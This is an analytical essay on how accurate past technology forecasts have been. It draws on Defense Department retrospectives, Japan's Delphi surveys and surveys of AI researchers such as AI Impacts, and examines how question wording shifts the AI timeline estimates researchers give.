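The Tauri Group, a consultancy, began the research as a project for the US Department of Defense. According to the trade site New Space Economy, researchers checked 310 forecasts in the first phase. In a 2012 extension, they drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were again the most accurate. But the conclusion about experts seems to rest on the 310 forecasts from the first phase, since Mullins, who worked on all three studies, links the 2013 article to that phase in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

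The team scored each forecast in two ways. An event was "realized" if it had happened by the time of the check, however late. A forecast was a "success" only if the event happened within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30 percent of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Whether a technology only had to exist to count as realized depended on the forecast's wording. In Mullins's example, "flying cars will exist by 2010" counts as realized, but "flying cars will be commonplace by 2010" does not.

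*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports forecast success rates by horizon, as found by Fye and colleagues. About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. These rates understate the drop in accuracy, because the permitted error grows with the horizon, from a year and a half on a five-year forecast to six years on a twenty-year one.

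Under these rules, every forecast that succeeds on "when" also counts as realized, so no method can score worse on "if" than on "when". An expert's higher "if" score is therefore not evidence of a special talent for judging feasibility. It is more useful to compare experts with other methods on the same score.

### A second sample reverses the ranking

Open Philanthropy commissioned a 2018 study by Mullins to test forecasts of ten years or more, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could verify 435 of them. The table below uses Mullins's counts to separate the events that happened at all from those that happened on time. It excludes 12 outliers and two forecasting methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each.

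| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened on time | On time, among events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 60% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 65% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 63% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 53% |

Expert opinion ranked last on every measure. Its success rate was 2.8 times lower than that of quantitative trends. Predicting events that never happened accounted for a factor of 2.0 in that gap, and getting the dates of real events wrong accounted for the remaining factor of 1.4. In this sample, experts were worse at judging whether events would happen than when, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found.

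This is still weak evidence against experts in general. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single report, written by Gordon and Helmer for the research institute RAND in 1964, while about half of the quantitative forecasts were United Nations population projections, so the methods were forecasting very different things. The RAND report was also vague. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) quotes one of its forecasts from the study's data, that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count. Another of the report's forecasts was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, which fits that description, had existed since 1942.

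Mullins states that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21 percent of the time. The data don't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded 17 percent of the time. The statistical test showed only that this rate was not clearly worse than guessing. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find the guessing baseline convincing.

The effect of the forecast horizon also disappeared, as ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 percent of the time and forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded 37 percent of the time. The two studies got different results for experts and for long horizons, even though their teams overlapped and they used the same scoring rule. The choice of documents probably affected the results more than either study could correct for.

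### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record of expert technology forecasts. Since 1971, its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years, in which experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that panels of specialists later checked the first five surveys, which covered 644 to 1,149 topics each, and found that about 70 percent of the topics had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) also reports about 70 percent for a later check of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys.

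Most of that 70 percent is partial realization. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the results for each survey about twenty years later.

| Survey | Checked in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
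| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

These experts were usually right only if partial realization counts. The panels could be generous. By the end of 2009, they had rated as partly realized an "artificial intelligence technology" that imitates the brain's thought process, which the experts of 1992 had expected in 2017. A change in the topics may explain part of the decline in full realization. From the third survey on, more topics concerned widespread use, which is hard to judge and which the panels often rated as "partly" realized.

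Yokoo's figures do not directly test timing. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often too hard to say in which year a technology had arrived. Topics repeated across surveys give some indication of how well experts judged timing. In 1977, experts predicted a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The surveys of 1982, 1987 and 1992 moved the date to around 2000, then a few years later, then to 2007 or 2011. The ninth survey, in 2009, predicted 2023. From 1977 to 2009, the predicted date stayed between 14 and 21 years away.

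Other topics came true earlier than predicted. Experts surveyed just before February 1997 predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. That February, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames the Delphi method's use of the median answer, which hides the minority who see a breakthrough coming. In the fifth survey, experts predicted that 46 life-science topics would come true after 2010. By the end of 2009, 29 of them had at least partly come true.

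The ninth survey also separated two dates that this kind of forecast usually mixes. Experts expected cheap, efficient thin-film solar cells to be technically established by 2019 but in general use only by 2027. For the cancer treatment, the dates were 2023 and 2032. So experts expect a delay between a working technique and its adoption when asked about both, though the delay they expect may be too short.

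Transport forecasts did badly even by the standards of these surveys. A 2026 study of 647 observations on 167 transport topics from the Japanese surveys found an accuracy of about 25 percent, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. The second round, which is supposed to improve the answers, was slightly less accurate than the first (23.4 versus 26.4 percent). Both rounds cover the same topics but scored differently, so the score presumably depends on dates as well as on whether the technology appeared.

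The transport researchers also found that a second round can spread the experts' estimates further apart. But Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions in the tenth survey made the experts' opinions converge, especially about timing, and moved the estimated date two or three years later for around a fifth of topics.

### Why predicted technologies failed to appear

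Japan's panels recorded why each predicted technology had not arrived, and the most frequent reason overall was technical problems, not the money, demand and organization that are commonly blamed for bad timing. In medicine and health care, technical problems accounted for more than three quarters of the cases. The technologies they held up included an HIV vaccine, which the fifth survey had predicted for 2003, and the wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors, predicted for 2008.

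Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space, and sometimes the most common one. The panels attributed the lack of a disposal method for high-level nuclear waste to social problems. Alternative technology was adopted instead of the worldwide digital telephone network predicted for 2004. Social problems and weak demand accounted for a larger share of failures in the early surveys because those surveys had more topics with a social side.

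These records are evidence against the idea that experts judge the technology correctly and are wrong only about the economics. But the judges were technical specialists, and what looks like "technical difficulty" can be a lack of money, since a large research program might have solved a problem that a small one could not. The transport study offers a more economic explanation. Accuracy was lowest for technologies in mid-development, when they were first entering practical use or undergoing early improvements. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that many technologies fail at this stage for commercial reasons, and that experts struggle to tell which of several workable designs will win. Battery and hydrogen cars both worked, for instance, but it was hard to foresee that batteries would dominate.

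### The most expert are the most optimistic

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found that the more respondents said they knew about a subject, the more optimistic they were about it, in both a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Tichy attributes this bias to the experts' personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it.

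Two findings fit this explanation. The bias was larger for organizational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, where the open questions are less likely to be scientific. Top experts who worked in business were also more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy still considers self-rating a sound way to choose experts, but recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less about the field.

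This is the best support in these studies for the common view's explanation of bad timing, but it is limited. The Austrian survey was only four years old when Tichy wrote, so few of its predictions can have come due. The top experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but that doesn't establish how far either group was from the truth.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which is also hard to explain by optimism alone. Mullins found the same balance in long-range forecasts. When the RAND experts' predictions came true, the events happened about six years earlier than predicted, on average.

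Part of the explanation is that a dating error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. If an expert predicted a machine for 1985 and it still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast was at least 33 years too early, but it is left out of the average error. In Mullins's sample, 39 of the 58 expert forecasts were excluded because the predicted event hadn't happened. Errors in the remaining forecasts can be balanced, or even lean toward pessimism, while the forecasts as a whole are too optimistic. Some of the missing events will never happen, and those forecasts were wrong about whether the event would occur, rather than when.

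### Scoring well on "if" without foresight

A forecaster can score well on "if" and badly on "when" just by choosing goals that people are working on, without any insight into feasibility. Suppose someone lists 100 goals that well-funded teams are pursuing and predicts that each will arrive in exactly ten years. Each goal has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and the forecaster has no idea which will come first. The forecaster's score on "if" will be about 40 percent after 10 years, 64 percent after 20 and 79 percent after 30. The score on "when" will be only about 22 percent, counting a prediction as correct if the goal arrives within three years of the predicted date.

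Yokoo reports the same rise in real records from the Japanese surveys, where the share of fully realized topics increases with time. The share levels off at about 70 percent, which suggests that some topics were out of reach for decades or had become obsolete.

Choosing goals takes some knowledge, but we can't tell how much from a list of only positive predictions. Muehlhauser notes that forecasters can get many predictions right by making only easy ones, and that most old studies have no simple baseline, such as a poll of educated laypeople, for judging how easy the questions were. A person who answered "yes" to every topic in the Japanese surveys would have matched the experts' 70 percent. Predictions that something will not happen would be a better test, but very few of these studies include any.

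Kott and Perconti describe a study in which researchers in 1981 gathered predictions about 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine expected to happen and nine not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) had proved correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from decisive.

A similar study covered cognitive rehabilitation, which helps people regain abilities such as memory after a brain injury. In 1987, fifty licensed professionals judged whether each of 31 developments would occur and, separately, when. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked the answers against national databases and the recollections of 12 practitioners. The professionals were right about whether a development would occur roughly 80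 percent of the time, and their dates were accurate to within one to five years. Their mistakes about occurrence were mostly in expecting developments that did not happen. Experts with that bias would be more trustworthy when they call something infeasible than when they call it feasible. However, this was one small field, and its members could help make their own predictions come true.

### From old technologies to AI

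"If" in these studies differs from a feasibility judgment about AI. A forecast that an HIV vaccine would exist by 2003 assumed that scientists would make the necessary discoveries along the way, not that the methods of 1992 were sufficient. Its outcome therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster judged known methods well, since the forecast could have failed despite good judgment or succeeded because somebody invented a new method in time.

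The distinction between expert and quantitative forecasts also fits AI poorly, because the same person can make both kinds. *Outlook for Space*, in which NASA extrapolated measured trends, was one of the most accurate documents in Mullins's sample, with 19 of its 28 forecasts succeeding. An AI researcher who fits a scaling law to past training runs is also extrapolating a measured trend, whereas one who names a year in a questionnaire is giving an expert opinion. If the result of Fye and colleagues holds for AI, fitted trends should predict timing better than expert opinions do, regardless of who fits them.

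Kott and Perconti come closest to separating the existence of a technology from the decision to use it. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s and around 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology was available. A technology counted as available if a system had passed its tests, was for sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any country. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because armies often don't adopt a technology widely until there is a war. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), puts the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

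That is much higher than most of the success rates above, which suggests that decisions about use cause some of the apparent errors in technology forecasts. But the test was also easier, because a technology could arrive at any time before the deadline, assessors could give partial credit, and predictions that were too vague were excluded. In the same study, forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons. Adoption can't explain that difference, because it wasn't part of the score.

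Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in the cost and capability of the underlying technology, which were already visible in 1967.

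This advantage carries over to AI only where a similar trend exists, as it does for the price of computing. Cotra's forecast relied on much more limited data for algorithmic progress.

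## What surveys of AI researchers ask and what the answers show

Most older technology forecasts assumed that inventors would find new methods, so they can't show how well experts judge existing methods. A few surveys have asked machine learning researchers about existing methods without asking for a date. Many more have asked for dates, and the answers vary widely with the wording of the question.

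### Whether, without a date

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*. For the study, they and a group of machine learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne trained an algorithm on these labels, applied it to 702 occupations, and concluded that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The labels had no dates, and the study did not forecast wages, equipment prices or regulation, from which dates could be derived.

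Frey and Osborne checked the labels by training the algorithm on half of them and having it predict the other half. It did well, which shows that the labels were consistent, though they could still be wrong. Later researchers mostly challenged the step from the labels to the 47 percent. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the share of jobs at high risk in 21 countries at only 9 percent, because people with the same job title often do different tasks. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) estimated 14 percent for 32 countries. Both studies built on Frey and Osborne's original judgments about the 70 occupations, so neither tested whether those judgments were right.

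Such a test would be difficult. The label "automatable" could still be correct for an occupation that employs people, since employers may have had other reasons not to automate it. The label "non-automatable" could also be correct for a job that a machine now does using methods invented after 2013.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) came closer to asking for a pure feasibility judgment. It asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the compute and data that could come to exist this century. This statement specifies known methods and sets a loose limit on resources. Only 17 percent of those who took a side agreed.

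The 83 percent who disagreed that scale could solve any important problem didn't necessarily think it would achieve little, since a researcher who expected it to solve 19 of 20 important problems would also have had to disagree. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fifty percent thought that solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and 51 percent thought it would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. These claims are riskier because a system that solved the problems without such help would refute them.

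The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified for the survey, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. Answers to at least one question that gave no date differed by region. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and compute, understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so the two groups may have disagreed more about what the word means than about what the models could do.

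Respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer. On average, they expected 47 percent to agree with the statement about scale, 30 percentage points more than actually did. This was the largest error in the survey's predictions. If researchers misjudge opinion in their own field this badly, the views of the most prominent people in the public debate are a poor guide to what experts think is feasible.

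For its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics. In its best-known result, cited in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76 percent of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and just over 55 percent chose reasoning while 31 percent chose AI with a physical body. If a share in that range answered the AGI questions, the 76 percent represents between about 110 and 200 people.

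"Unlikely" is also vague. One question in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues defined it as a probability of 10 to 40 percent. By that definition, an AAAI respondent who thought current approaches had a one in three chance of producing AGI could have answered "unlikely."

The term "current approaches" is also imprecise. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. These techniques are decades old, so a system that combined them with today's language models would use only known methods, but many people wouldn't call it a scaled-up version of current AI. Doubts about current approaches also don't imply that the goal is impossible. The same report's chapter on AI with a physical body found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far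 to human-level performance.

### What "feasible" leaves in the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys that ask for dates. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as its 2016 and 2022 surveys, so readers can compare the answers over time.

The survey covered 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...", and to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so. Two other questions covered human work in general. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is achieved when machines could be built to do every occupation better and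 more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

These instructions exclude which products a laboratory chooses to make and how quickly customers adopt them. Respondents still have to estimate when a task will become feasible, which depends on money and hardware. Even a researcher who knew exactly how much compute a task requires would have to forecast every factor in effective compute to answer the question.

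The general questions depend even more on economics because they include the phrase "more cheaply". A machine that performs surgery better than any surgeon but costs more than a surgeon earns would not count, so the date also depends on wages and the price of running the system.

Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That presumably rules out a world war, but it's unclear whether it rules out a slump in investment. In the NLP survey, 30 percent of respondents expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62 percent expected this within thirty.

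### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The 2023 survey, whose results appeared in a journal in 2025, had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They were 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted. For each question, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three pairs and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reached 50 percent in each of the three surveys.

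| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, during which ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from four more venues in 2023, but this doesn't explain the change, since respondents from the two original venues gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

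Surprising evidence should change a forecast, so a large revision isn't necessarily a fault. But the dates for specific tasks changed far less than the HLMI date. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50 percent date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023, even though the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier. The answers could be consistent if HLMI depends mainly on very hard tasks that were not on the list. Still, it is odd for researchers to expect HLMI sooner while expecting most of those 18 tasks, which are part of it, later.

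Another comparison raises a similar doubt. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, but expected HLMI in only 24. These answers imply that machines would outperform people at every task three years before they solved such a problem. This isn't a strict contradiction, since a problem that no human has solved may not count as a task that human workers do.

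Individual forecasts also vary widely around the averages. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers of respondents who named a year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Of these, 15 percent said 7 years or less and 15 percent said 50 years or more. Researchers seem to underestimate this spread. When AI Impacts asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44 percent answered "not much" and only 10 percent answered "a lot".

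Experts in other surveys disagree as well. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower.

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys should not ask AI researchers for predictions, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. Their own survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in mid-2024, asked about worries and attitudes instead. Their criticism applies more to the way people usually report forecasting surveys, as a single year, than to the data, which show the disagreement clearly. Adamczewski's remedy is to publish the range of answers. For instance, the middle half of respondents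 gave anywhere from a 1 to a 60 percent chance of full automation by 2048.

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, so more recent dates from the same series may exist. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon" in a reply to AlexChalk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

The 2047 date is compatible with the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey, because AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" allows any method that researchers invent in time, whereas AAAI asked only about current approaches. A date in the AI Impacts survey therefore doesn't show what the respondent thinks known methods can do.

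### One question, two dates

AI Impacts asked every question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and gave the number of years until the milestone had each chance of being feasible. The other half received fixed numbers of years and gave the probability for each. Adamczewski's figures for HLMI show that the two versions led to different forecasts, although they should have led to the same one because both sets of answers are points on the same curve.

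| Wording | First median answer | Second median answer | Third median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

The chance of HLMI within 20 years is 50 percent in the first row and 30 percent in the second. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the 50 percent date was 17 years away when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Fixed years led to later dates in both 2016 and 2022.

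Answers also depend on the question format when the question is about a single occupation rather than all human work. Among respondents who were asked to name the year by which retail sales would have a 50 percent chance of being automated, only about 15 percent named a year later than 2043. Among those who were given the year 2043 and asked for a probability, the median answer was 50 percent, so about half thought the chance of automation by then was 50 percent or less.

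Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which wording produces more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally. The headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two sets of answers, one of which puts the date twice as far away as the other. A survey that used only one wording would have reported a date around 2040 or around 2057, and readers would have had no way to tell that the date depended on the wording.

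The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski pooled the answers about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, and used the median respondent at each point instead of the average. This gave a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose it mainly for convenience.

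### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. In all three surveys, researchers put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, although it should come no later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but offer several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption of no major disruption, so respondents who expected a catastrophe or a long interruption of science would give later dates for FAOL. But to explain the gap, the delay would have to last for decades, and many respondents would have to notice the difference in wording even though separate groups answered the two questions.

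The order of the questions may have influenced the answers more. Before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Those who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had usually just considered a few narrower tasks, most of which the group expected machines to do within ten years. Thinking about the hardest jobs first could easily make full automation seem further away.

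A third possibility is that respondents thought of "tasks" as mental work and of "occupations" as including physical work, which robots still did poorly. The survey contains some evidence against this. When respondents named occupations likely to be among the last to become automatable, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care came third, and neither construction nor repair work was in the top five. Computer scientists may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate, but these answers don't suggest that respondents were thinking mainly of physical work.

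Respondents may also have read adoption into the FAOL question despite the instruction, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy. They would then have to expect adoption to lag feasibility by about seventy years. Experts in Japan's ninth survey expected new techniques for solar cells and cancer treatment to come into general use eight or nine years after they first worked. Seventy years is strikingly long by comparison, even though replacing every worker is a much bigger change.

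The word "task" may explain part of the gap. It suggests something short and well specified, whereas an occupation includes unwritten responsibilities, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. On this reading, the researchers made two reasonable forecasts about different events, and anyone who treats HLMI as the automation of all human work is mistaken. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the surveys weren't designed to separate them.

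Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). This seems to support the earlier date, but each projection covers only one area, and full automation can't happen until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

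Some of the late dates given for full automation of labor (FAOL) may reflect doubt that it is possible at all. Adamczewski found that opinion on FAOL was extremely polarized, with one large group of respondents giving it a chance near zero by 2080 and 2100 and another giving it a chance near 100 percent. Among respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50 percent chance and gave one, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. A few people must have entered enormous numbers, probably to mean "never".

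The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted always approach 100 percent eventually, so a respondent who thinks full automation is impossible appears in the results as someone who expects it very late. Suppose that 40 percent of respondents consider it impossible and the other 60 percent give it even odds by 2060. The average probability for 2060 is then only 30 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the second group's probability reaches 83 percent, which may take many more decades. The published date would match neither group's view, and it would look like pessimism about timing even though the groups disagreed about feasibility.

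### Instability, accuracy and cause

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate the dates can be. If one group puts the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50 percent and another puts it at 30 percent, at least one group must be off by 10 points or more. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have had the same knowledge on average, and the difference between their answers is an error caused by the wording.

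This is only a lower limit on the error, and both groups could be wrong by far more. The combined forecast could also be close to the truth, because averaging many poor estimates sometimes cancels out their errors. Consistency does not prove accuracy either, since a researcher could give the same wrong date in response to every wording. Researchers' accuracy can be measured only from forecasts that have come due. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts on AGI have no track record of predicting it, which makes their calibration hard to judge.

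The framing effects are poor evidence that researchers misjudge dates because they know too little about money and hardware. Respondents given fixed years knew as much about chips and investment as those given fixed probabilities, yet they gave a date twice as far away. Ignorance of economics may make people easier to sway, but so would a lack of practice in estimating probabilities. Laypeople are also highly sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

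Another plausible cause is that respondents had thought little about the subject. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Most of the others probably came up with an answer on the spot, and such answers tend to depend on the numbers in the question.

Neither the NLP survey nor the AAAI survey tested its undated question with two equivalent wordings, so nobody knows how much the 17 percent or the 76 percent would change if the question were reworded. Replacing "any important problem" with "most important problems" would surely have raised agreement with the NLP statement, but it would also have changed the claim. The results therefore do not show that researchers' views on feasibility are more stable than their views on timing.

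### A survey question in three parts

A survey could separate feasibility from timing by splitting the HLMI question into three. The version below, for a hypothetical 2027 survey, omits "more cheaply" because that condition makes the answer depend on chip prices and wages, when the question should be technical. Respondents state how likely "never" is and, separately, give amounts or years for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming that the answer isn't "never". A checkbox for "never" would be less useful because a researcher couldn't use it to record a 30 percent chance that known methods will fail.

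| Question | Answer | What "never" means |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the methods of 2027 and ordinary refinements of them, how much training compute would it take to build a system that does every task better than human workers? | Compute requirement in FLOP | Even 10^40 FLOP would not be enough |
| Suppose the largest affordable training run is 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and grows threefold a year until 2040, then stays constant. When could a laboratory first build the system, using any methods available by then? | Feasibility date on a stated compute path | Nobody will find a sufficient method with that much compute |
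| When will such a system first exist? | Arrival date | Nobody will ever build it, for any reason |

The compute requirement is a feasibility judgment with a definite limit. Researchers can estimate it without forecasting investment or chip production, and a laboratory that eventually uses the stated amount on those methods can show whether the estimate was too low. A researcher who gives a high probability of "never" here but an early arrival date would be expecting a new invention.

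The date on the stated compute path also reflects how fast the respondent expects methods to improve. Suppose a researcher gives 10^33 FLOP as the median requirement and 2033 as the median feasibility date. By 2033, compute on the stated path has grown by a factor of 729, to a little under 10^30 FLOP. Better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 1,400 in six years, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. Readers can compare this implicit forecast of algorithmic progress with measured rates. If the implied rate were a hundredfold a year, the researcher would either have a theory that predicts unusually fast progress or not have thought the answers through.

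The arrival date also depends on everything else, including investment, chip supply, regulation and whether any laboratory wants to build the system. If the same researcher expects the system to arrive in 2041, the eight-year gap after 2033 means they expect compute to grow more slowly than the question supposed or laboratories to hold back. An arrival date before 2033 would mean they expect compute to grow faster than the question supposed.

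A survey meant to detect framing effects should ask some respondents to name years and others to give probabilities, as AI Impacts does, and ask a third group for both. Because AI Impacts gave each participant only one wording, its data show that the groups' answers conflict. They don't show how many individuals would contradict themselves if asked both ways, or which answer those people would keep after noticing the conflict.

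All three answers would also make a wrong date easier to explain. If compute followed the stated path and the system was still infeasible long after 2033, the researcher made a technical error about either the requirement or the progress of methods. If a laboratory could have built the system in 2033 but nobody did until 2050, the researcher's technical judgment was sound, but they misjudged what laboratories would do.

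## Dated forecasts that have come due

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of the same 32 tasks. AI can now do many of them, so we can compare some of the predicted dates with the actual ones. Forecasters outside AI research have answered similar questions since 2022. Comparing their answers with the researchers' is the most direct way to find out whether researchers get dates wrong because they lack broader knowledge.

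### Seven milestones that AI has reached

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, but AI Impacts showed each task to only a few dozen of them, and one task to 24. In 2023, each task received about 250 answers. The table gives each survey's forecast of the year by which the chance of success would reach 50 percent.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
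| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2019 |
| Write concise, efficient, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, given only a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy setting as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2023 |
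| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2025 |
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch and from a set of specifications, with no further human input | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | 2025 |
| Solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, with no further human input | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

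The years for the 2016 and 2022 surveys are the medians listed in *Through a Glass Darkly*, where Alexander also graded the first four milestones. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues give exact dates in their text only for the tasks forecast to take longest. They put the other tasks within ten years, and the payment site by 2028.

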